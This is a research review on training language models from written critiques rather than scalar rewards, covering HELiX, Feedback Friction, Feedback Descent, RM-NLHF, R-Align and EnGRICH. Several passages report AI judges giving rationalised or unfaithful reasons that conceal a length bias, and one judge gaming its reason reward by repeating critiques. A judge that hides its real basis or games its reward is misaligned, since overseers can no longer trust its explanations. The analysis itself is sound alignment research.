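With pass/fail feedback, the learner has to try whole solutions one at a time, which takes up to 100,000 attempts. If it knows which step is the first wrong one, it can try options for that step until the error moves further along, so it needs at most about 10 tries per step and 46 attempts in total. A correction fixes one step after each failure, which reduces the maximum to 6 attempts, and a full solution ends the search by the second attempt. The bounds leave out constant factors, but they are close to these worst-case counts.

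A vector of scores that marks each of the five steps right or wrong also works well here. The learner can test a new option for every step at once, so it needs at most ten attempts, compared with up to 46 if a comment only locates the first error, though receiving corrections is still better. In real mathematics the marks would be less useful, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones and marks after the first error may mean little.

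More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that if the penalties are scaled suitably and the feedback can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one. By this measure, learning from such feedback is never harder than learning from rewards.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the learner can recognise when a comment contradicts a hypothesis, and that it can work out how good each action would be if a hypothesis were true. These assumptions cover most of what extracting information from text requires, so the theory doesn't show that language models can do it.

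The guarantee also assumes a weak form of truthfulness, which is that the feedback is unbiased. This excludes, for example, a judge who consistently mistakes length for quality, however detailed the judge's comments are. Small errors don't invalidate the guarantee, but they can permanently weaken it. If the learner misjudges rewards by up to 0.05, the bound on its losses rises by 0.1 per attempt, and more practice doesn't remove this increase.

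The framework covers a model that reads feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, so it does not support the claim that training preserves the information.

Xu and colleagues designed HELiX, an algorithm with a guarantee. It keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. That action either earns a high reward or helps rule out the hypothesis that predicted it.

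HELiX's guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Over $T$ attempts, regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on average loss per attempt falls to a tenth after 10,000 attempts. The usual guarantee for learning from rewards grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so its bound on average loss would fall to a hundredth. HELiX matches that rate only with further assumptions about the verifier. Learning from text can therefore be exponentially better than learning from rewards in some tasks, even though its general guarantee is weaker.

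### Battleship and Minesweeper

In the practical version of HELiX, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) proposed three hypotheses and an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues compared this with the same model reasoning about one hypothesis and acting on it.

In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it received a map and learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, which type. In Minesweeper, it had 20 moves to uncover the safe squares without hitting a mine. HELiX earned more total reward in both games, and much more in Minesweeper, but it used about four times as many tokens.

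Both players received the same feedback, so the games show that considering several hypotheses helps, but they don't show that text is better than scores. The feedback was mostly hits, misses and counts of neighbouring mines, which is hardly richer than numbers.

The researchers also checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the proposed hypotheses included the true one at about 96% of steps. This gives the assumptions some support, but in one of the paper's transcripts the model reasons about a two-cell ship, even though the game's ships have three, four or five cells.

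### Whether models use the feedback they receive

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. A model could attempt each question up to ten times. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and often a full solution. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

With these explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, 26.7 percentage points more than with the bare message "The answer is wrong!" This is good evidence that text can carry more usable information than a pass/fail verdict, at least when the writer knows the answer.

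But every model levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models ended 15% to 25% short. Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never corrected. In 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to apply it. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence or its familiarity with the subject. Making models avoid their earlier wrong answers helped, but didn't close the gap.

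Models also failed to use simple verdicts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three different wrong answers leave only one possibility, yet models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Pass/fail verdicts contained all the information needed to find the answer, so the models failed for some other reason. Jiang and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

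The models had the most trouble with unfamiliar rules. When asked to multiply numbers under altered arithmetic rules, no model got more than 20% right after ten attempts. The explanations were also worse on this task, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores.

### Whether the feedback is true

A critique can be long and detailed but still wrong. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, and a critic misjudges 10% of the correct ones and 10% of the faulty ones. Its verdict gives 0.53 bits of information about whether a program is correct, while a complete and reliable set of tests gives the full bit with a single 1 or 0. *DIANOIA* (2026) proves more generally that a written verdict with any chance of error leaves some uncertainty about correctness, so it recommends running the program whenever possible. The critic may still be useful for explaining how to fix the program, which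 the tests can't do.

STRIDE limits the damage from false critiques by rewarding only correct final answers. If a bad critique makes every restart fail, all the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues say this guarantees harmless improvement. That seems too strong, because a restart could reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which training would then reinforce. Still, the method proved robust to poor critiques. With a verifier that wasn't trained within STRIDE, the generator scored 75.2% on MATH500, slightly above GRPO's 74.6%. GPT-5 judged that the verifier located errors correctly only 8% of the time before training and 68% after.

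This safeguard, like MulFeRL's, requires answers that a program can check. For emails and stories, a false critique may go unnoticed, particularly if the judge that wrote it also evaluates the revision.

### Editing text instead of weights

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses feedback to improve a piece of text, without converting the feedback into a training signal or changing the model's weights. The text can be a prompt, code that draws a picture, or a molecule written as a string of characters. A language model reads the best version so far and the accumulated comments, then writes a new version. An evaluator picks the better of the two and explains why. The method keeps the winner as the best version and adds the explanation to the comments, whichever version wins.

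The most demanding test was designing molecules that bind to six proteins of medical interest. A docking program simulated how strongly each molecule would bind, and the score combined binding strength with a measure of how suitable the molecule was as a drug.

In an example from Stanford AI Lab, one molecule scores 5.04 and another 4.24. The detailed feedback shows that the first is more drug-like but binds more weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second attach to the protein. A chemist could infer from this feedback, but not from the scores alone, that adding an amine to the first molecule might help.

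| Method | Average score on six proteins |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent, told only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Repeated sampling without feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent, with comments about other molecules | 7.81 |

Feedback Descent also needed 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT on average. For three of the six proteins, it found a molecule that scored higher than any in a database of about 260,000. Giving it comments about other molecules worked worse than giving it no feedback, so the content of the comments mattered.

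The "text", however, consisted largely of numbers, such as a count of rotatable bonds and an estimate of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat. It also included comparisons with known compounds. The language model received background information on each protein as well, whereas REINVENT learned only from the score. The experiment is strong evidence for detailed feedback, but weaker evidence for feedback in words. It would be useful to test the same language model with the numerical score of every earlier molecule, since the version in the table learned only which of two molecules was better.

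Lee and colleagues also tested false feedback on three of the proteins by shuffling some of the comments. The average score fell from 10.14 to 8.86 when they shuffled a quarter of the comments, but was 9.29 when they shuffled half and 7.26 when they shuffled all. They describe this as a graceful decline, but shuffling only a quarter lowered the score substantially, and the higher score at half suggests that the results vary considerably between runs.

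Their theoretical argument compares comments to gradients. If each comment points, on average, in the direction of steepest improvement, the number of steps needed doesn't depend on how many features could change. A grid search needs exponentially more points as features are added, but it is an especially poor way to use scores. Methods that estimate a direction from scores usually slow down only in proportion to the number of features. Learning from comments slows down in the same proportion in a variant that Lee and colleagues analyse, where each comment covers just one feature.

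### Whether training preserves the information

Feedback Descent preserves comments word for word and uses them to improve a piece of text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Song and colleagues tested it as a substitute for training the weights of their Llama model. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, it scored 5.5%, slightly below the untrained model, while the version of RLTF that learns to predict critiques scored 88.0%. On MATH500, it scored 41.5%, about 4 points above the untrained model and 11 points below GRPO.

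The method did much better on the stories in LitBench, where it scored 8.25 out of 10, well ahead of GRPO and not far behind RLTF. This may be because written advice can get a model to use a skill it already has, such as adding vivid detail, but can't easily teach it to solve a kind of puzzle it almost always gets wrong. The method didn't help with all writing, though. On WritingBench it scored 5.30, lower than the untrained model.

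Training the weights doesn't necessarily preserve the information either. Verdict extraction discards the critique before training starts. Two-attempt GRPO keeps the critique in the prompt, but Song and colleagues point out that its objective would still make sense if meaningless tokens replaced every critique. Their test with one-sentence verdicts is better evidence than SDPO's lead over GRPO that the content of critiques can reach the weights, because that lead also reflects SDPO's separate advantage for every token.

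Text can help most when every attempt at a problem fails, because pass/fail rewards then provide no signal. On such problems, STRIDE's restarts reached the right answer 6.8% of the time with comments and 3.8% of the time from the same places without comments. Knowing where to restart therefore accounted for more than half of the 6.8% success rate.

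## The claim that textual rewards are easier to interpret

A developer might want a judge to write comments even where they add little to a policy's training, because a person can learn more from a critique than from a score of 0.4. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* credits generative reward models with "greater interpretability and accuracy" than scalar ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to written judgements as an attempt to make reward models less opaque.

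Leike and colleagues made a more guarded version of the claim in 2018. They expected that a reward model's internal representations would not correspond neatly to short phrases by default. Developers would probably have to train for that match "without producing rationalizations", which are reasons composed to justify a decision that had some other cause.

They also cite a definition of interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a person. This definition covers several different claims. A critique is legible if a person can understand the reason it gives, and faithful if that reason produced the verdict. A developer may also hope that the critique explains what the policy learned from the verdict. Anyone can understand "No apology and no new date", but the words alone don't establish that this reason produced the verdict or that it explains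 what the policy learned.

### Reasons written before and after the verdict

Suppose two reward models compare the replies to the professor and agree on every verdict. One writes "A is better" and then explains that B has no apology. The other gives the same explanation first and then writes "A is better".

A language model computes each token from the text before it, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced the verdict. It only shows what the model writes when it has to justify A. The explanation might still be accurate, since it and the verdict come from the same reading of the two emails, but a reader can't confirm that from the text alone.

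When the model writes the critique before picking a letter, the critique is part of its input and could have influenced the choice. But the model had processed both emails before it started the critique, and its internal state may already have favoured A. The critique would then be a rationalisation, and it would look the same as a faithful one.

A researcher can directly test whether a critique's stated reasons affect the verdict by changing them. The researcher could stop the model just before the verdict, replace "B has no apology" with "B has the warmer apology", and let it finish. If the probability of A barely changes, the stated reason probably had little effect. The researcher would also have to delete any sentence that names the winner, because otherwise a model that only copies its own conclusion would appear to follow its reasons.

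Recent studies of judges mostly compare their reasons with people's instead, but some results bear on this question. Wang and colleagues had a judge list its reasons before its verdict, and tried rewarding it only for listing the reasons people had given. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning, so putting the reasons first evidently doesn't force the verdict to follow from them.

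Reasons can also improve while accuracy stays put. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared models with and without extended thinking on HelpSteer3. With thinking, the share of GPT-5's correct verdicts that came with an unsound reason fell from 20.5% to 11.7%, yet its verdicts became slightly less accurate, at 76.0% instead of 77.5%. (The two versions may have got different pairs right, so this is only suggestive.)

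### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often a model judging two responses picks the right one for a poor reason. It tested several models on response pairs from HelpSteer3's validation set, where people had chosen the better response and written critiques. The model's critique was flawed in 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.24% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The paper also found that correct answers to mathematics problems almost never came with invalid reasoning.

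The difference is how easy it is to be right by luck. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right once in a thousand attempts, while a judge that picks between two responses at random is right half the time.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge either finds the real difference between two responses or guesses at random. On average, every wrong guess is then matched by a lucky one, so a judge with accuracy $a$ has a share $1-a$ of wrong verdicts and an equal share of lucky ones. The proportion of its correct verdicts that are lucky is

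$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Lucky share predicted by the formula | Flawed share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 54% | 44.2% |

Pure guessing would produce figures of roughly the right size, but no real judge behaves this simply. Some of the reward model's mistakes were presumably not random guesses, and the two larger models may have used shortcuts that work more than half the time, such as preferring the better formatted response.

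### How the study defined a flaw

The researchers compared each of the judge's critiques with a person's instead of checking directly whether it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the core arguments from both critiques and counted the matches. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same response. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's arguments that match) with recall (the share of the person's arguments that the judge found). A critique counts as flawed if its F1 is 0.5 or less.

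Suppose a person criticizes response B for lacking an apology and a new date, and the judge criticizes it for lacking an apology, having a rude tone and giving too little detail. One reason matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The judge's critique counts as flawed, although all three of its reasons may be true. A judge that gave two reasons and matched one would also fail, with an F1 of 0.5.

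To check this proxy, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini's F1 scores matched 45 of those labels. When the researchers asked Gemini directly whether each critique was right, its answers matched 36, and those of the much smaller GPT-4o mini matched only 13. Comparison with a human critique is clearly the better method, but 49 cases is a small sample, and the usual 95% interval for 45 out of 49 runs from about 81% to 97%. Agreement anywhere in that range leaves enough error to noticeably change a figure like 26.10%, which also depended on Gemini assessing its own critiques.

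Lai and colleagues also used HelpSteer3 but defined a flaw differently. They had Gemini 3 Pro combine several people's reviews into one reference explanation and then decide whether a judge's critique captured the reference's decisive points. By this measure, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, less than half the earlier figure. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and 59.0% for RRM-32B, an open reward model trained to reason about its verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it had also written the references and marked the critiques.

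The references have a more basic problem on the study's two other benchmarks, which contain labels but no written reviews. For these, Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which response was preferred and asked it to explain why, so the explanations used as the standard for a sound reason were written after the verdict.

Wang and colleagues measured the share of the points in people's explanations that a model also gives as reasons for its verdict, which they call rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 break explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points and had 19 models list their five most important reasons for each verdict. The best models recovered only about 40% of people's points. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

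In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly preferred response B. o3 identified that the advertisements in response A were too long and never named the product. o3-mini listed B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, but didn't check the length of either response. o3 recovered three of the four points that humans had made, and o3-mini recovered none.

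### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

These studies all measure whether a judge gives good reasons. Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with a poor reason "deceptive alignment", but a poor reason need not be deceptive. o3-mini may have chosen response B because of the emoji. If so, its explanation was faithful, and readers could use it to see how the judge was flawed.

The table shows how the two properties can come apart when a judge picks the polite reply to the professor over the curt one.

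| What produced the verdict | Reason the judge gives | Matches the person's reason | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing apology | The missing apology | Yes | Yes |
| Length | Length | No | Yes |
| Length | The missing apology | Yes | No |

The last case is the dangerous one, because the critique looks ideal and conceals the judge's bias towards long replies. Rewarding a judge for matching people's reasons could move it from the second row to the third without changing how it chooses. That is the risk behind the 2018 warning about rationalisations, and a score based on similarity to human critiques can't detect it. (People's written reasons may be rationalisations too, so even a perfect match with them wouldn't settle the matter.)

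### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models by rewarding a correct verdict and ignoring the critique. Suppose a judge writes eight critiques of the same two responses, A and B, and A is better. Two critiques identify the missing apology and pick A, three pick A because it has tidier paragraphs, and three pick B. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives all five correct verdicts the same advantage, 0.77, so training makes the three unsound critiques more likely along with the two sound ones.

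Wang and colleagues compared a judge before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on both verdicts and reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| People's reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that only praise one response | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

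During training, both versions of the judge earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts. The one trained on verdicts alone stopped citing specific evidence and made more generic statements, such as calling one response "more detailed". The researchers think it often picked a winner before praising it. The rise in one-sided praise fits that explanation, but we can't tell from the counts when the judge settled on a winner.

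Lai and colleagues found the same effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. Training on verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that share hardly changed.

This kind of training also makes critiques less useful to a reader. For example, a reader can easily understand "The code has a logical error" but can't check it without knowing where the error is.

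### Rewarding the reasons

The remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for overlap with the human critique:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and F1} > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and F1} \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. R-Align is stricter and gives a reward of 1 only when both the verdict and the reason are right, and 0 otherwise. The table applies the rules to the eight critiques, with λ at 0.5. (Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, but using GRPO's formula throughout makes the rules easier to compare.)

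| Critique | Verdict only | RM-NLHF | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reason, picks A | 0.77 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Unsound reason, picks A | 0.77 | 0.41 | −0.58 |
| Picks B | −1.29 | −1.22 | −0.58 |

RM-NLHF still rewards lucky verdicts, though only a third as strongly as sound ones. R-Align penalizes them as much as wrong verdicts. This removes the incentive to guess, but it also penalizes a judge that gives a valid reason the reference lacks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it rarely matters, because the strongest models' reasons mostly agree with the references. However, another language model wrote the references, so this agreement is weak evidence that the problem rarely matters.

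A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with RM-NLHF reached 73.8% accuracy on HelpSteer3, compared with 71.3% for the same judge trained without the bonus. The paper reports that the RM-NLHF judge averaged 64.8% over seven benchmarks, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The judge trained without the bonus averaged 61.6%, so the gain is about 1.9 percentage points, not the 3.2 calculated from the printed averages.

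The critiques changed more. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" appeared more often, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs using only the judge's critiques, 87.2% of the edited programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone.

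Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons first. Their 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, up from 75.7% with training on verdicts alone. A judge that had only learned to recite better reasons would be unlikely to choose better responses. Results like this therefore suggest that the new reasons, or whatever the judge learned in order to write them, affect its verdicts, but they don't show that any particular critique is faithful.

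### A scalar model that scores the critiques

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, which are expensive to collect. Of the 164,062 pairs used to train the RM-NLHF judges, only 36,255 had a critique. For the remaining 78%, RM-NLHF trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM takes the question, both responses and the judge's critique, and returns a single number. It is a copy of the judge's language model with a new final layer, so it has the design of an ordinary scalar reward model.

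Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed was simpler, but it worked worse than giving no bonus. MetaRM also had to keep learning while the judge trained, because a version frozen at the start became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. When the researchers hid half of the human critiques, the continuously updated MetaRM trained a judge about as good as one trained on all of them.

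This brings back the problem that written critiques were supposed to solve. If MetaRM predicts 1.4 for one critique and 1.1 for another, nobody can tell why from the scores. The finished judge still writes in plain language, but for most of its training data, an opaque score determined which critiques it learned to write.

A judge can also learn to game such a number. In long training runs, the judge repeated the same critique, and its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. To prevent this, the researchers instructed the model that scored similarity to check for repetition first. An earlier version of the reward, which measured only recall, had taught the judge to list as many criticisms as possible.

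### EnGRICH

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace MetaRM with a model that writes. Their system includes a rubric generator that reads the question and both responses and lists one to five points that a good critique should cover, such as "Response B: offers no new date". A verifier then labels each point as a match if the judge's critique covers it correctly, missing if it doesn't fully cover it, or incorrect if it contradicts it. With $m$ matches, $u$ missing points and $e$ incorrect ones, the critique's score is

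$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the rubric for the two emails has four points. The critique covers the missing apology and the missing date, leaves out A's explanation, and wrongly calls B's tone polite. Its score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique hadn't mentioned tone, its score would have been 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The reward is $1 + 0.5q$ for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

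The rubric and its labels are also used when all eight of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong. The judge is told which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, but not which response is better, and writes a new critique and verdict. Training uses the new attempt only if its verdict is correct. The procedure resembles MulFeRL, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. It also comes close to the direct test of faithfulness, since giving the judge different reasons sometimes changes its verdict. But a second attempt might have succeeded without the rubric, and Li and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't assume otherwise.

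The judges were trained on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The first two rows of the table show average scores on seven benchmarks. The last two show the share of correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques, as defined in RM-NLHF but marked by GPT-5.5.

| Measure | Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| Average score | RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
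| Flawed critiques | EnGRICH | 28.1% | 17.1% |
| Flawed critiques | EnGRICH without a reward for reasons | 34.2% | 25.8% |

Ordinary GRPO on verdicts alone averaged 65.9% with Qwen3-4B and 67.4% with Gemma3-12B. In this replication, RM-NLHF did slightly worse than GRPO with Gemma3-12B and barely improved on it with Qwen3-4B, although it was meant to replace GRPO. EnGRICH's lead is more convincing, but the critiques from both its judges still agreed only weakly with human critiques. Their F1 was 18% to 19% on a stricter measure that compares every separate point.

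EnGRICH is also easier to inspect than MetaRM. A developer who wonders why a critique scored 0.57 can read the four points and find the one marked incorrect. But the points themselves could be wrong. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, training rewards the rubric generator when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. A rubric could do that by favouring features that often accompany the winning response, even if people didn't prefer it for those features. Li and colleagues caution that their score measures a critique only against the rubric supplied and doesn't guarantee agreement with people. After training, the judge runs without the rubric generator, so readers have no rubric to check its critiques against.

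### Whether the reasons explain what the policy learned

A critique can faithfully explain a verdict without fully explaining the policy trained on it. Under verdict extraction, the policy's update uses only the label or score. Suppose a judge prefers polite emails for exactly the reason it gives, but the polite emails in the training data also happen to be longer. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the winning emails, so the policy may learn to write long emails as well as polite ones, even though none of the judge's critiques mention length.

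Leike and colleagues described a related problem, the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the trained agent appears to be maximising. It can arise even when the reward model is right, for instance because the agent explored too little or training stalled. They also argued that a reward model should be easier to interpret than a policy, and that someone who understands it knows what the agent is trying to accomplish. This last claim is weaker when there is a gap, because the agent then appears to be maximising a different reward.

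An experiment by Lai and colleagues shows that judges with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the right response almost equally often on three benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, where they scored 74.7% and 74.1%. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on tests of science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

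Across the handful of judges tested, the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated with the policies' average performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These figures are rough because there were so few judges, and several were variants of the same two models. Still, they are a good reason to read a judge's critiques before training a policy on its verdicts. The quality of the judge's reasons seems to predict whether the policy will improve, but not what it will learn to do.

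Someone has to examine the policy to find the side effects of training. RM-NLHF tracked one likely side effect, a change in response length, and found that its judge led to shorter responses than a judge trained on verdicts alone. In comparisons between the two resulting policies, judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers 52.3% of the time and the other policy's 39.4%, so longer answers can't explain the win.

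### What labels can reveal

A discrete label explains little about a single case. If a judge marks a curt email "bad", the label doesn't show the student or the developer whether the problem was a missing apology, a missing date or the tone. An error category such as "tone" is more specific, but doesn't identify the offending words.

Labels are much easier to audit in large numbers than critiques. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of emails of different lengths. People prefer the longer email in 550 pairs, and the judge picks it in 750. A short program can find this discrepancy, which no single critique would reveal. If only 20 of the critiques mention length, the developer also has evidence that many of the stated reasons are incomplete or unfaithful. The judge might be responding to something that often comes with length, such as detail, so the developer could then pad some emails with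 empty sentences and see whether the verdicts change.

Labels can even be faithful in a limited sense that critiques can't. When software computes a rubric's total as a weighted sum of yes-or-no answers, those answers account for the total exactly. A reader can see, for example, that an email lost 0.25 because it didn't propose a new date. The judge's reason for answering "no" to that item is still as obscure as the reason behind any other label.

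Auditing thousands of critiques usually requires converting them into labels first. To measure how training had changed their judge's critiques, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 tag each one for seven kinds of flaw, including vagueness, one-sided praise and self-contradiction, and then counted the tags.

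## Correcting a model in words, and what it costs

Advocates of labels and critiques also claim that they make it easier for a person to correct a system than scores do. How easy a correction is depends on what the person corrects. Suppose a chatbot keeps writing emails that propose no new date. The student can reply "Add a date", which fixes one email. As Tayal and colleagues note, such a comment leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next student's email will have the same fault. A developer can instead correct the reward model by training it on new examples in which emails without a date lose to emails with one. If the judge already checks for a date, the developer can correct the mapping, for instance by doubling that item's weight in the rubric. A new reward model or rubric weight affects the policy only after more training, but then it affects every email the policy writes.

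### Turning comments into a reward model

In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) tested whether people could teach a reward model by commenting. Their 26 participants, most of them university students, watched an agent cross a grid of 5 by 10 squares, some with pictures of household objects. Only the participants could see the grey path marking the right route. In each of four rounds, the agent took ten steps, each up or to the right, and the participant wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet."

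GPT-4o translated each comment into labels. Its prompt contained the comment, the squares the agent had visited and the positions of the objects. GPT-4o first classified the comment, because "to the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a past step or advice about a future one. It then listed the squares the comment referred to and labeled each 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it). For "Go above the clock", it labeled the square above the clock 1, even if the agent had never been there.

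The reward model kept an estimate for each square $s$:

$$\hat{r}(s) = \frac{0.5 + k_s}{1 + n_s}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of labels the square has received and $k_s$ is how many of them are 1. A square with no labels has an estimate of 0.5, and a single label of 1 raises it to 0.75. The agent then took the route with the highest total. The reward model is therefore numerical, and the comments only supply its training data, much as Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018.

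In some sessions, participants also read five short tips, such as "describe places by nearby objects" and "don't mention the grey path". The researchers compared the comments with two simpler kinds of human feedback and with correct rewards from a program.

| Feedback | Source | What it judged | Exact path found after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total reward | Program | The whole route | 0% |
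| Correct label for each square | Program | Every square visited | 25.0% |
| Short verdict, such as "terrible" | Participants | The whole route | 0% |
| Choice of the better route | Participants | Two whole routes | 0% |
| Comment, without tips | Participants | Squares mentioned | 0% |
| Comment, with tips | Participants | Squares mentioned | 25.5% |

With the tips, the first comment cut the agent's error (the number of steps off the path) by 42%, and four comments cut it to about a third of its starting value, which was significantly better than four choices between routes. Without the tips, comments did no better than choices (p = 0.55). The average comment was about 17 words with or without the tips, so the tips changed what people wrote without making them write more.

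Martín-Urcelay and colleagues claim that comments reduce the number of interactions a person needs, but they fixed that number at four and measured the remaining error. They don't report how many choices between two options would have reduced the error as much as four comments did. A rough count suggests the reduction is real. Ten moves, each up or right, allow up to 1,024 routes. Four choices can narrow these to 64 at best, and identifying a single route would take at least ten.

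Much of the benefit seems to come from judging squares separately, which doesn't require language. By the fourth round, correct labels for the visited squares did as well as comments with tips, so a person who could click on individual squares might do about as well as one who writes. Comments with tips did better after the first round because they can also mention squares the agent hasn't tried.

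The comparison with choices was also somewhat unfair, because commenters could tell the agent where to go, while the other participants could only judge what it had already done. Unlike many chatbot users, the participants knew the right answer.

The paper has two further experiments, with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's Cube, but one of its authors wrote all the comments. Ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40%. On the cube, the agent had to make an orange X on the front face. It did so after ten comments but made no meaningful progress with ten preferences. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five orange squares in place, a problem that a person watching can notice and mention. However, all ten comments on the cube stated the goal outright, which a preference can't do. The result shows that language is convenient for giving instructions, but it is weaker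 evidence that language is good for correcting a reward model that has learned the wrong thing.

### What people write without coaching

Most users give chatbots no feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset in which only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained any, and some of that was as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to giving feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. For example, a user may be unable to check an answer or to explain what is wrong with it. Twenty people then used both ChatGPT and a version with six interface aids designed around these barriers, and they gave more and better feedback with the aids. Like the tips in the grid experiment, this result suggests that people can write useful corrections but need help.

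The effort a person puts into corrections may also matter. In *Cognitive Twins* (2026), participants corrected a model of their own thinking. Those who wrote longer, more complex corrections saw larger improvements, while brief acknowledgements left the model almost unchanged. Average ratings of how well the model matched the person rose only from 81.6% to 82.4%. The length of a correction may not have caused the improvement, since people whose models had more faults also had more to write about.

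*Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) required less from the people giving feedback. In each of five rounds, 50 members of the public rated videos of a robot and could add a remark such as "arms barely moved". After each of the first four rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the language model that generated the gestures, using 4,000 samples of feedback in total.

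Some studies of user feedback use language models in place of real users. In two of the experiments in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash plays the user. A language model also wrote the casual comments that Luo and colleagues used. Simulated users cost less than real ones, but they can't show how often real people would bother to comment or how clear their comments would be.

### Correcting the mapping

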